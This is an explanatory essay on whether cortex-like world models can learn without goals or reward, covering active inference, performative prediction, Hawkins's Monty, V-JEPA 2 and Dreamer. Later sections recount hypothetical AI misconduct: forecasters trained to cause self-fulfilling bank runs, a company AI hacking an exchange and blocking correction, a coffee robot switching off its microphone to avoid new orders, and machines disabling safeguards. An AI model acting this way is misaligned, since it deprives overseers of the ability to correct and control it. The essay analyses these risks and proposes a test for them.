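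Suppose your elbow is bent at 90 degrees and the motor cortex predicts the sensations of an elbow at 60 degrees. Stretch sensors in the muscles signal 90 degrees. Circuits in the spinal cord compare this signal with the prediction, and the mismatch excites the nerve cells that contract the muscle. The arm moves until the signal matches the prediction. The knee-jerk reflex works the same way, except that a doctor's tap creates the mismatch by stretching the muscle. In vision, by contrast, a mismatch goes up to the cortex and corrects the prediction.

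Adams and his co-authors tested this idea against anatomy. In the visual system, for example, the fibres that carry signals down from higher areas spread more widely than those that carry signals up, and they adjust the activity of their targets more than they drive it. If the motor cortex sends predictions, its outgoing fibres should resemble the downward visual ones. They do in most of the features compared, with the main exception being the layers of cortex where the fibres begin. Adams and his co-authors also cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation in a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started. This suggests that the signal specifies where the arm should end up, though other researchers dispute the result because the stimulation was so unnatural.

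Even if the signal does specify an end point, it may not be a prediction. An older theory, threshold control, also holds that the brain sets the conditions under which reflexes take over, but in that theory the setting isn't a forecast, just as setting a thermostat to 20 degrees isn't predicting 20 degrees. *Active inference and speech motor control* describes the predictive account of action as still under debate.

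The account also starts after the goal has been chosen. It explains how a predicted arm position becomes a movement, but not how someone reaching for a glass settled on the glass. Adams and colleagues replace the costs and rewards of conventional theories with prior beliefs about desired movements. They say that a few of these beliefs are inborn and most are learned, but they don't examine the beliefs' origins in any detail.

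In active predictive coding, a theory by Rajesh Rao and colleagues, each cortical module predicts both how the state of the world will change and which action to take. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes how the modules form a hierarchy. A higher-level state, such as being in a certain building, generates a model of how things change at the level below, such as how one moves around a room. A higher-level action, such as going to the food, generates a policy for the level below, which might activate the spinal circuits for walking and turning.

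If Rao is right, no part of the cortex is only a map, because every module includes a policy. But "predicting" an action here means producing one, and something has to make the module produce useful actions. *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (2023) notes that Rao and colleagues train the policies with reinforcement learning. So although their theory mixes knowledge and policy much more thoroughly than Hawkins's does, it still needs a reward.

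### Why not sit in a dark room?

The standard objection to active inference is that the best way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, quiet room and stay there, which animals generally don't do. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation in which Friston defends the free-energy principle, Chris Thornton represents information theory, and Andy Clark represents philosophy.

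Friston answers that how surprising a dark room is depends on what the animal's model predicts. If an animal expects to be in the dark 5% of the time, each moment of darkness has a surprise of 3.0, even if nothing happens in the room. For a cave animal that expects darkness 99% of the time, the surprise is 0.01. Friston accepts that a dark room is the right place for species that live in caves.

Thornton replies that this makes the principle too easy to satisfy. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all built to minimise surprise and looking at a blob of pink pixels. They differ only in how they assign probabilities. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob. The second expects blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture, so it leaves and settles in front of a tartan flag. The fourth concludes that a pink elephant is on the pitch and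 flees. If the principle allows any set of expectations, it is consistent with anything a robot might do.

Friston thinks evolution determines which expectations an animal has, because animals whose expectations fit their environment badly will die out. Clark agrees that evolution rules out some expectations, but points out that a single forest supports many kinds of animal with very different expectations. He also doubts that minimising free energy explains every important feature of the human mind, since some may be accidents of evolutionary or cultural history.

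Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so it doesn't explain why someone would leave. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction of what would happen to him there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A theorist could add a prediction that one doesn't stay in dark rooms, but Sun and Firestone say this is either false, because most people make no such prediction, or so flexible that it could explain any behaviour. They compare it with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty for the same reason.

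They also ask why a prediction should lead to action. A thirsty person who predicts that she is drinking, and finds that she isn't, could remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it usually takes less effort. Evolution may have made some predictions impossible to drop, but people who are fasting or on hunger strike do seem to drop them.

### Are the built-in priors drives?

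Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that each prediction has a *precision*, the confidence the brain gives it. The brain revises predictions with low precision and acts to fulfil those with high precision. Predictions about things like blood sugar are optimistic and have high precision from birth. A hunger striker has temporarily given predictions based on her ideals more precision than predictions about being fed. On this view there is no essential difference between a goal and a belief, and one can turn into the other. Their example is a child whose view of herself as brilliant at maths works as a goal until bad results turn it into an ordinary belief about her ability.

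In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is only optimistic if it matches what someone wants, so a theory that relies on optimistic predictions still relies on desires. They doubt that anyone would stay even in a dark room where a drip and a thermostat kept the body in perfect balance. They also consider pessimistic predictions. A man who predicts that he will drink too much tonight may ask his friends to stop him, but if predictions fulfil themselves, he should drink even more to avoid being wrong.

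The EFE formula can explain this because it gives the man two distributions. He forecasts that he will probably get drunk, but he prefers to stay sober, so he calls his friends. But this explanation works only if forecasts and preferences are different things. If Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that they are the same, they need another way to explain why the man's prediction that he will get drunk doesn't fulfil itself.

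Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer an explanation that relies less on optimism. They argue that an agent that wants to make few errors in the long run has to explore, which will take it out of the dark room. This is plausible for a young animal, but it doesn't explain why someone plays a favourite song for the hundredth time, or why a terminally ill patient finally takes the trip she always wanted. Sun and Firestone mention both examples.

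The inborn priors are effectively drives, since a fixed, high-precision expectation of normal blood sugar is a built-in source of urgency. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and to dehydration as examples of innate priors, and most people would call these hunger and thirst. Robinson and Berridge's rats had never been short of sodium before they approached the salt lever, so any "expectation" of normal sodium that led them to it must have been at least partly inborn.

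*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* compares active inference with and without prior preferences. Without them, the agent only matches its beliefs to the world, whereas an agent with preferences seeks out the observations it prefers, which is why it leaves the dark room. The agent without preferences is fairly close to Hawkins's map, although the EFE formula would still make it curious.

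Klein, in his contribution to the exchange, compares the problem to one in linguistics, where a theory can generate all the right sentences and still be wrong about how the brain produces them. "Prior" and "drive" may describe the same behaviour equally well. Whichever word we use, the stimulation experiments in rodents suggest that thirst starts below the cortex.

The theory would be a stronger objection to Hawkins if precision works as Van de Cruys and colleagues describe. They think an action can gain precision through repetition, and that people pick up goals by adopting the expectations of their parents and peers. A strong enough expectation about one's own future could then become a goal without any reward. Habits are weak evidence for this, since a robot that turns left only because it expects to would still fail the blocked-arm test.

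### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor with no built-in preferences can also affect the world if people read its predictions. Suppose a bank keeps enough cash to pay out 30% of its deposits, and a newspaper prints a daily forecast of withdrawals. When the forecast is below 30%, only people who need money come in, and they withdraw about 5% of deposits. When the forecast is 30% or more, everyone panics and tries to withdraw everything.

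Forecasts of 5% and 100% are both correct, but a forecast of 50% is wrong because it causes a run. Someone who only wants to be accurate has no reason to choose 5% over 100%, even though the 100% forecast destroys the bank and the 5% forecast doesn't. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this influence of predictions on what they predict "performativity". The term also covers forecasts that make themselves false. For example, if the government guaranteed all deposits whenever the newspaper forecast a run, the run wouldn't happen.

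In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied repeatedly retraining a predictor on the results of its own predictions. They call a predictor *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They proved that retraining settles on such a predictor when the world responds weakly enough to the predictions. For example, if 5% of a bank's deposits would be withdrawn anyway and each percentage point of forecast withdrawals adds half a point, a first forecast of 50% leads to withdrawals of 30%. The next forecast is 30%, followed by 20%, 15% and 12.5%, approaching 10%, the only forecast that matches the withdrawals that follow it.

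The panicky depositors respond so sharply to forecasts that the final forecast depends on the first one. If the first forecast is 20%, withdrawals are 5%, and the forecast stays at 5% from then on. If the first forecast is 40%, everyone withdraws, and the next forecast is 100%.

### When training rewards steering

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine that predicts anything its users ask about, and people there begin to worry that it might manipulate the world to make its predictions come true. Whether they should worry depends on how the machine learns.

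A predictor that learns from a fixed record, such as last year's withdrawals, has nothing to gain by steering the outcome, because the outcome is already settled when it makes its guess. Byrnes therefore calls this "postdiction", and it is how language models learn to predict text.

Regular retraining on new data is riskier, because the predictor can drift into a self-fulfilling forecast, as the newspaper did after starting at 40%. Still, each round of training treats the latest data as given and fits the predictor to them, so the predictor isn't rewarded for having made the world easier to predict. However, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that methods for reaching stability may implicitly favour models whose data vary less.

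Training rewards a predictor for steering outcomes when it accounts for the predictor's influence on them. Suppose that forecasting a bank run causes one, and that withdrawals vary around 5% by about 2 percentage points on calm days but are always exactly 100% in a run. The best calm forecast then has an average squared error of 4, while the forecast of a run has an error of 0. A training method that tries out forecasts and keeps whichever gives the smallest error will learn to cause bank runs. A company that tested many forecasters on live customers and kept the most accurate would get a similar result, even if each forecaster had learned from a fixed record.

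There are good reasons to train systems to account for their own influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops ways to do this because stable predictors can perform far worse than the best available one. A lender, for instance, should account for how its decisions affect whether people repay. In the bank example, though, forecasts are scored only on accuracy, and the most accurate forecast is the most destructive.

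A forecaster that picked its forecast in order to produce a run would have a goal. But its accuracy score would reward it for what happens in the world, so it is not quite a counterexample to the claim that prediction alone produces no goals. An engineer could easily miss this difference, because the formula for the error is the same and the only change is that the forecast comes out before the outcome is settled.

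Language models are an intermediate case. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* likens the next word in a model's training text to sensory input, and the model cannot influence that text during training. Once people use the model, its own words become part of the text it continues, and they may lead to actions in the outside world. *a case for llms as self predictors* treats those words as actions that close a loop between the model and its surroundings. A prediction can come true through this loop, but the model learns to steer outcomes only if someone trains it further on the results.

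### Can a learner without reward learn to think?

Byrnes uses self-fulfilling predictions to argue that a predictor without reward would not think very well. He pictures the cortex as a large collection of small models that compete for influence, which they gain by predicting correctly and by leading to reward. Without reward, they would compete on accuracy alone, and predictions that come true whenever the brain adopts them are all equally accurate.

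"I will move my arm" is one such prediction, if the cortex is connected to the arm. So are predictions about one's own thoughts. Someone stuck on a maths problem might predict "I will now try a simpler case" or "I will now read the question again". Whichever she adopts will come true, even if only one of them ever helps her solve the problem. Byrnes concludes that a learner without reward couldn't discover when to break a problem down or give up on a dead end. He made the argument when GPT-3 was a leading language model. He accepted that such a system could answer questions whose answers come straight to mind, and said he might be wrong about harder questions.

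This would be a problem for Hawkins's plan, because a cortex without motivation would then think poorly as well as fail to act. It would also fit the mental emptiness that patients with basal ganglia damage describe.

Language models show a gap in the argument. A model that learns from text predicts other people's thoughts, which are already written down. If a mathematician wrote "let us try a simpler case", a model that predicted "let us read the question again" was wrong, and training will correct it. Accuracy can therefore favour one way of thinking over another. It tends to favour good ones, because people mostly write up the attempts that worked. Models trained only to predict text could solve many school maths problems step by step when given a few worked examples. The people who wrote the text had their own reasons for wanting the answer, and the model learns the thinking that resulted,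 much as a robot trained on a hungry rat's log learns to turn left.

The strongest language models now solve research problems that had defeated experts. After training a model to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for things like correct answers and working code. Byrnes would expect this, because finished proofs and articles leave out most of the dead ends, so a reader learns little from them about when to give up. But it doesn't prove him right, because reward may only make the model more reliable at using methods it had already learned from text.

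A fairer test would give a purely predictive model many attempts at each hard problem and compare it with the same model after reward training. If the predictive model sometimes succeeded, reward would mainly be helping the model choose among ways of thinking it already had. If it never succeeded, even after a great many attempts, Byrnes's argument would look much stronger.

The experimenters would have to be careful about what counts as purely predictive training. Suppose they let a model attempt thousands of problems, keep only the correct solutions, and train it to predict those. Each training step is ordinary prediction, and the model never receives a reward. But by discarding the wrong answers, the experimenters have made the choice that Byrnes says can't be made by accuracy, so the value signal is in the selection of the data.

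## Monty: a machine built on Hawkins's theory

Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own reasons. Hawkins prefers a learner that collects its own data by moving sensors over objects, as he thinks the cortex does. He has helped build one called Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed that the cortex repeats one basic circuit. Viviane Clay, Niels Leadholm and Hawkins published the design in 2024, the year Hawkins founded the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that develops Monty.

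Monty's programmers had to specify where every movement comes from, which Hawkins could leave vague in his book. Their design isn't conclusive evidence of what a real cortex does.

### Learning a mug through a straw

Monty consists of sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. Each learning module is a simplified cortical column. It gets its information from a sensor module that detects only a small patch of the world. The sensor module sends the patch's location, the direction its surface faces, its curvature and its colour.

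The learning module stores this information in a coordinate system fixed to the object. Suppose the sensor is on the rim of a mug and moves 5 centimetres straight down. The module records what the sensor detects at a point 5 centimetres below the rim. After enough movements, it has a set of points in the shape of a mug.

To recognise an object, the module keeps a list of hypotheses, each combining an object, its orientation, and the sensor's position on it. After every movement, the module compares each hypothesis's prediction with what the sensor finds. A good match raises the hypothesis's score, and a mismatch in shape lowers it. A mismatch in colour doesn't lower the score, because a mug, for example, can be any colour. The module gives its answer once one hypothesis leads all the others by a fixed margin.

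In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, including Hawkins, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. They trained Monty on views of each object from 14 angles.

| Test | Objects recognised |
|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% |
| Familiar orientations, noisy sensors | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| New orientations, noisy sensors | 88.1% |
| New orientations, noisy sensors, every surface the same blue | 73.1% |

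Guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. Monty also learned quickly. After one view of each object, it recognised about half of them in new orientations. A vision transformer (a common type of neural network for images) trained from scratch on the same views recognised about 30%. One already trained on 14 million other images learned to name the objects about as efficiently as Monty.

Monty received no reward for any of this, and Leadholm and colleagues compare it to Tolman's rats, which learned mazes before there was food in them. This is good evidence that a system can learn a useful model of objects without value signals. But during training the experimenters gave Monty labels for each object's identity and orientation. The team designed Monty to be able to learn without these labels, but didn't test that here.

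Monty also adds memory for every new object, so it never has to choose what to leave out. The theoretical comparison of food models with lamp models showed that values help a learner most when its capacity is limited, and this experiment didn't limit Monty's.

The programmers gave Monty simple rules for moving its sensors before it had a model to use. An eye-like sensor scans each object in a spiral, while a finger-like sensor follows the surface and tracks features such as the rim of a mug. These rules guide exploration without relying on food, water or any other reward.

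### A source of goals in every column

Once Monty has some models, it can use them to decide where to look. Each learning module contains a *goal-state generator*, which proposes a position and orientation for the sensor. The motor system then works out how to get the sensor there.

In the 2025 experiments, the generator used a *hypothesis-testing policy*. When two objects are both still plausible, the module lines up its models of them in the positions it thinks they occupy. It then chooses a point on the leading object using this rule:

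i* = argmaxᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

The x's are the points on the leading object and the y's are the points on its closest rival. For each x, the module finds the distance to the nearest y. It picks the x with the greatest such distance, because looking there should best distinguish the two objects.

In an invented example, a mug and a can of soup are the same height and both have a radius of 4 centimetres, but the mug's handle sticks out another 3 centimetres. Points on the mug's outer wall are also on the can's wall, so the distance there is zero. The outer edge of the handle is 3 centimetres from the nearest part of the can. The module sends the sensor to the handle if the mug is the leading hypothesis, or to the middle of the lid, where a mug would be open, if the can is. The same method can distinguish two orientations of a single object.

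The policy made little difference to the results. Leadholm and colleagues added it to the finger-like sensor, which was already following edges, and tested each object in five new orientations with noise. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.4%, about three more correct answers out of 385, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. The researchers expect deliberate movements to matter more in harder tasks, which seems reasonable but has not yet been shown.

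### Whose goals are they?

A goal state meets the strict definition of a goal, since Monty represents a sensor position and selects movements to reach it. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins repeated that the cortex has no goals of its own, though it can work out how to achieve one it is given. But Monty's modules also set goals themselves, such as looking at the handle.

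The goal-state generator is also a hypothesis about the brain. In the forum thread *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, the project's team says it expects columns throughout the brain to generate goal states. The team tentatively places the generator in layer 5 of the cortex, where Hawkins says every column has cells that produce a motor output. If the team is right, a column both models the world and determines where to sense next.

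In *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?*, another forum user, xiaowenhao, asked whether building a model was itself Monty's motivation. Leadholm replied that each module does have a simple internal "motivation" to learn about and recognise objects. He added that one could regard prediction as a module's default motivation when nothing outside is driving it.

Hawkins's claim therefore needs a qualification. A learner like Monty seeks information and sets small goals, but its designers determine what the information is for. They chose object recognition as the task. They also set the confidence margin a module needs before it answers, and a limit of 500 steps if it never reaches that margin. An experiment typically ends when Monty recognises the object.

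Monty's programmers wrote its goal generator by hand, so its goals did not emerge from learning to predict. Monty is therefore consistent with the claim that prediction alone produces no goals. It can also recognise objects by moving its sensor at random, though less efficiently, so it does not show that a cortex-like learner must have such a generator.

When several modules propose different goal states, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence. A module's confidence is the score of its leading hypothesis divided by the number of observations it has received. This works because all the modules have the same task, identifying objects. If one module's goal were to find food and another's were to inspect a mug, confidence would be a poor way to choose between them, since a robot can identify a mug with high confidence while its battery is running out. The designers would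 need to give each goal a value that measures how much it matters.

### From looking at things to changing them

The 2025 evaluation covered only perception. Leadholm and colleagues write that they hadn't yet considered actions that change the outside world. Clay likewise said on The Jim Rutt Show that Monty mostly senses things and does little to manipulate them.

To use a stapler, a machine has to know how the stapler opens and closes as well as what shape it is. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* describes how the team plans to extend the theory to objects that change over time, which the team considers essential for systems that interact with the world. *2026 and Beyond* (2025) also listed adding capabilities among the project's goals. In spring 2026, the project posted videos about connecting Monty to MuJoCo, a simulator that calculates how objects move when pushed, and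 about using Monty for ultrasound. Ultrasound is still mainly a sensing task. In the application Clay described, the software would tell an untrained person where to move the probe and what the probe was detecting.

In his forum reply, Leadholm sketches how a later version might act. A module that models coffee machines could receive the goal "brewed coffee is in the machine" from another module that works to reduce mental fatigue. It could then send smaller goals to modules that model other things, such as power buttons. Leadholm thinks the top-level goal in the brain probably comes from structures like the hypothalamus and basal ganglia. In Monty, a human programmer might set it.

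This arrangement keeps the top-level goal outside the cortex-like part, as Hawkins wants. But the programmer would write only that goal, and the modules would derive the subgoals from what they had learned, much as the maze robot came to value the junction. A machine that makes coffee would have many such subgoals, and its designers couldn't list them all in advance.

Even a machine that acts only to gain information can do damage if it can handle objects. Hawkins told Rutt that if he had never seen a Rubik's Cube, he would try to open it along the cracks in case they were hinges. A robot testing whether a vase is hollow can weigh it, tap it or smash it. Smashing it may be the most informative, and a rule that chooses actions only by how well they distinguish between hypotheses doesn't take the damage into account.

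### The hungry old brain and the calm neocortex

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins imagines a conversation between the old brain and the neocortex to explain how motivation might guide a cortex. The old brain says that it is hungry. The neocortex replies that there has been food in two places nearby, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where tigers live. It says this calmly, without preferring either route. But the old brain associates tigers with danger, so when it hears "tiger", it releases chemicals that signal the neocortex to drop that plan.

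The conversation assumes that the old brain can interpret signals from the neocortex. But "tiger" is a learned concept, like debt, so on Byrnes's account the brainstem has no built-in access to it. A real brain needs some way to translate the concept into a signal the brainstem can use.

Byrnes examined this problem in 2021. He calls the part that approves or rejects plans the *judge*, and asks what an engineer should use as the judge. If it is another intelligent machine that understands the world, it needs motivations of its own, and the engineer faces the same problem again. If it is a simple program, it can't understand the plans it is judging.

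He uses Hawkins's own example of robots that build a base on Mars. Suppose a robot needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which has run out. The robot's cortex generates ideas about where to find some. The judge should encourage the promising ideas, but it has no concept of a lubricant.

Byrnes's solution is for the judge to learn by working backwards. It starts with a positive score for the finished base, though Byrnes doesn't know how an engineer would install even that. When the cortex generates a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to the base, the judge gives some of the base's score to the pattern of activity that means "oxygen machine". Later the gear gets a share of the oxygen machine's score, and the lubricant gets a share of the gear's. The judge stores a score for each pattern but no information about what the pattern means.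 Byrnes thinks the brain has a mechanism like this and that the basal ganglia are at least part of it.

He has since proposed a more detailed version for the brain, in which many small predictors each learn to forecast one bodily signal from the current thought in the cortex. One might predict a sweet taste and another crying. Together, their forecasts form a scorecard that the hypothalamus and brainstem can use without having to interpret the thought itself. In the tiger conversation, a predictor that had learned to associate tigers with fear would signal danger. The scheme could also explain why salt-starved rats approached a lever they had learned to avoid. The lever still had a negative learned value, but another predictor forecast the taste of salt, and the brainstem could give that forecast more weight in an animal short of sodium.

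If Byrnes is right, a machine with a motivation attached contains a map, a separate set of wants, and a large set of learned values tied to the map's patterns. Disconnecting the source of reward wouldn't remove those values, as with the simulated networks that learned to choose between juices.

One reader suggested to Byrnes that the judge could be a neural network that had learned to recognise good plans and so wouldn't need motivations of its own. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know how anyone would train it. The suggestion relies on Hawkins's basic idea, since the judge would be a model with knowledge but no motivations. It would still need examples of good and bad plans, and whoever chose them would be setting the robot's goals.

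Monty may make the judge's job easier than Byrnes supposes. Its models are sets of points in space, and in the experiments the researchers labeled each model. A programmer could find the model of a mug and attach a value to it directly. New learning also leaves most of the old models intact, so the value would probably stay attached to the right thing. This advantage is largest for household objects. Hawkins expects the same method to handle abstract concepts, but if a machine worked out for itself what "safe for the crew" means, that concept wouldn't have a label.

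### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Byrnes describes two ways a judge could go wrong. The first is that the programmers might give it the wrong instructions. His example is a machine that runs a company and has a judge that approves whatever raises the share price. At first it makes good business decisions. As it becomes more capable, it finds that hacking the stock exchange would raise the price much further, and that it should stop anyone from undoing this. Few people would choose such a crude goal for a very powerful machine, but a simple judge can only hold a simplified version of what its designers want, and a capable planner may find the cases where the two differ.

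The learned values could also drift away from the judge's ratings, even if the judge has the right instructions. Suppose the Mars robot has needed lubricant so often that the pattern for "lubricant" has a very high value. It might keep collecting lubricant after the oxygen machine is working, even though the judge would rate the result as having no benefit. Byrnes's own example is Hawkins, whose book includes advice on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Byrnes finds it odd that Hawkins wants to overrule his own built-in drives but expects machines to keep following theirs.

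The comparison is a little unfair, because Hawkins doesn't think the old brain's goals are worth keeping and assumes engineers will choose better ones. But if a human cortex can learn to work against the system that trained it, he still needs to explain why an artificial one couldn't.

### How much protection do the designers provide?

Hawkins accepts that attaching goals to a machine requires care. He told Rutt that someone has to assign them and that the risk comes from how people apply the technology. But he thinks nobody would design a machine to obey its first request and ignore all later ones.

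Byrnes answers with an example from Stuart Russell, in which a robot has the single goal of fetching coffee. Its owner comes over to ask for tea instead. The robot's cortex predicts that if it hears the new request, it will stop wanting coffee and the coffee will never arrive. The judge still scores plans by whether they lead to coffee, so it rejects listening to the owner and accepts the cortex's next plan, which is to switch off the microphone. The robot ignores its owner, though nobody designed it to, because it evaluates a change of goal using the goal it already has.

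Byrnes thinks designers should try to fix this by giving the robot a better goal, such as doing whatever its owner currently wants. But the judge would then have to recognise what the owner wants, which is much harder to program than recognising coffee.

Byrnes also favours safeguards like Hawkins's automatic brakes, especially while a machine is still learning and might do harm by accident. But he doubts that they would hold back a very capable machine with a reason to get around them. Unlike a car, which never tries to disable its brakes, a robot will look for a way to disable a simple program that blocks it from copying its own code if copies would serve one of its goals.

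Hawkins's best argument is that, to prevent people from stopping it, a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport, or a threat such as nuclear weapons. People already guard against each other gaining this kind of power, for instance by requiring more than one person to launch a missile. Limits on access don't depend on the machine's goals, so they can work even if its designers got those goals wrong, but the machine may be good at finding ways around them. The argument also doesn't depend on whether world models have goals, so it would be just as good if Hawkins were wrong about the cortex.

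Byrnes shows that Hawkins treats an unsolved problem as routine engineering, but he doesn't claim that things will definitely go wrong. His worst cases involve machines that can plan about anything, including their own microphones and the people who might switch them off. Monty's goal-state generator was already producing goals in the 2025 experiments, but it was safe because it could only propose sensor positions and so couldn't come up with such a plan.

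Researchers could test the coffee argument on a version of Monty that can act on its surroundings. They would give it a task in a simulator, include a switch that cuts off new instructions, and let it learn what the switch does. Then they would signal that a new task was coming and see whether it tried to use the switch.

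## Agents that plan with a learned world model

Monty received no reward, and its programmers wrote its source of goals by hand. Other agents learn a world model and then use it to achieve goals. In some of them, the model learns from video alone and receives a goal afterwards. In others, the model learns only what helps to predict rewards and choose actions. Comparing these two kinds of agent is a good way to find out whether engineers can train the world model first and add the motivation later, and what they lose by doing so.

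### A photograph as a goal

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model from Meta that learned without any reward. The network was first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It received clips with patches missing. A second, slowly updated copy of the network computed a summary of the missing parts, and the first network had to predict that summary rather than the pixels. It could therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

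This model could predict what would happen next in a video but not what a robot's actions would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze it and trained another network on top of it, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by remote control. The recordings included the arm's position in every frame, so the new network could learn how the scene changes when the arm moves. The researchers left out which task the operator was attempting and whether the attempt succeeded.

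Only then did they give the robot a goal, in the form of a photograph of how the scene should look. The software scores each possible action a by how far the predicted result is from the photograph:

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖

Here z is the model's summary of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, and P(a; s, z) is the summary the model predicts after action a. The summary of the photograph is z_goal, and the bars measure the distance between two summaries. The software tries 800 actions inside the model, searches more closely around the best ones, and repeats this ten times, which takes 16 seconds for each action it chooses. It then carries out the best action and starts again from the new camera image.

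The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that learned to imitate human operators and also received goal images. Each figure below is based on 20 attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
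| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is strong evidence for separate learning. No reward influenced the model, yet it was good enough to guide a robot towards goals that people chose later. But the tasks were short, and people did part of the planning. For picking up and placing an object, Assran and colleagues supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. The software switched between them on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

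The formula compares the whole scene with the whole photograph, so it doesn't distinguish the cup that someone wants moved from a pen that happened to be lying beside it in the picture. If the pen has since rolled away, putting it back would also improve the score. Hawkins expects designers to know which goals they supply, but even a goal given as a single picture can include things that nobody thought about.

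V-JEPA 2 follows part of a design that Yann LeCun, one of its developers, proposed in 2022. In that design, a world model predicts the results of actions and a separate *cost module* determines how bad those results would be. Part of the cost module is hard-wired, so learning can't change it, and would cover things like pain and hunger. Another part learns to forecast the hard-wired costs. LeCun's design is close to Byrnes's division of the brain, with the hard-wired costs corresponding to the Steering Subsystem. It has the same complication, because the forecasts are learned values.

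V-JEPA 2 tests LeCun's ideas about world models much more than his ideas about motivation. The only quantity it minimizes is the distance to a goal photograph, and a person supplies a new photograph for each task. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model, two 2026 systems that also predict summaries instead of pixels, likewise test mainly his ideas about world models. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems without anything like hunger, using a planner that searched for actions to bring the predicted state close to a goal state.

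### Dreamer: practising inside the model

The Dreamer agents are an intermediate case, since reward affects their world models but isn't the main training signal. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, and was published in Nature in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. This version handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons.

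Dreamer 3 has three networks. The world model turns each image into a compact code, learns to rebuild the image from that code, and predicts the next code from the action taken. It also predicts the reward. A critic estimates value and an actor chooses actions, and both learn from 16-step sequences that the world model generates. In the real game, the actor picks each action without looking ahead, so the agent uses the world model to plan only during training.

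Reward influences this world model in two ways. First, the model is trained to predict reward, which pushes it to encode whatever reward depends on. To test how much this matters, Hafner and colleagues trained agents on 14 tasks while preventing the reward and value predictions from changing the model's codes. In other runs, they let those predictions shape the codes but prevented image reconstruction from doing so. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on image reconstruction, which doesn't use reward.

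An earlier experiment with version 2 gave a more mixed result. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), blocking the influence of reward prediction on the model's representations improved performance on 15 games, worsened it on 22 and made no difference on 18. If a world model needed reward to be useful, we would expect performance to worsen on many more games. The paper suggests that representations tied less closely to past rewards may work better in unfamiliar situations.

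Reward's other influence on the world model is harder to remove. The actor chooses actions to gain reward, and those actions determine which parts of the game the world model can learn about. Neither experiment tested this influence, because the agents still collected their own data while pursuing reward.

Dreamer 4 removes that influence by learning from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The network first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, without reward. It then also learned to predict rewards and to imitate the players on particular tasks. Finally, it practised in situations it predicted itself, using reinforcement learning to improve on what the players had done.

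Dreamer 4 uses one large network for both the world model and the policy, with small output sections for actions, rewards and values. The second phase trains this shared network, so learning about rewards can alter the world model a little. In the third phase, Hafner and colleagues froze the shared network and let reinforcement learning change only the action and value sections. They mention that training everything would have helped slightly but required more computation.

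The agent is also designed to keep its task from biasing the world model's predictions. The parts that choose actions receive information from the world model, but the world model receives no information about the task, so the task can affect a prediction only by changing the agent's actions. If the world model did receive that information, it might predict diamonds around the next corner when the task was to find diamonds, because players with that task often found them.

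The choice of recordings could have caused a similar problem. Half of the training data was sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues used these successes to train the policy but not the world model. To avoid "optimistic generations", they trained the world model only on the other half, which was not selected for success. A model that learned about jumping over lava only from players who made it across would predict that every jump succeeds, and an agent that practised inside it would learn to jump carelessly. Even without a reward table, the model's predictions would be biased towards what the players wanted.

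The finished agent had never played the real game during training, but it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was still far from expert, since experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

Dreamer 4 learned about Minecraft mostly by watching video of people playing it. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as one that had all of them. It achieved 85% of the possible improvement on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. The movements of other people were enough for the model to learn from, although Hawkins thinks a learner needs to move its own sensors. Those people still had to decide where to go and what to look at.

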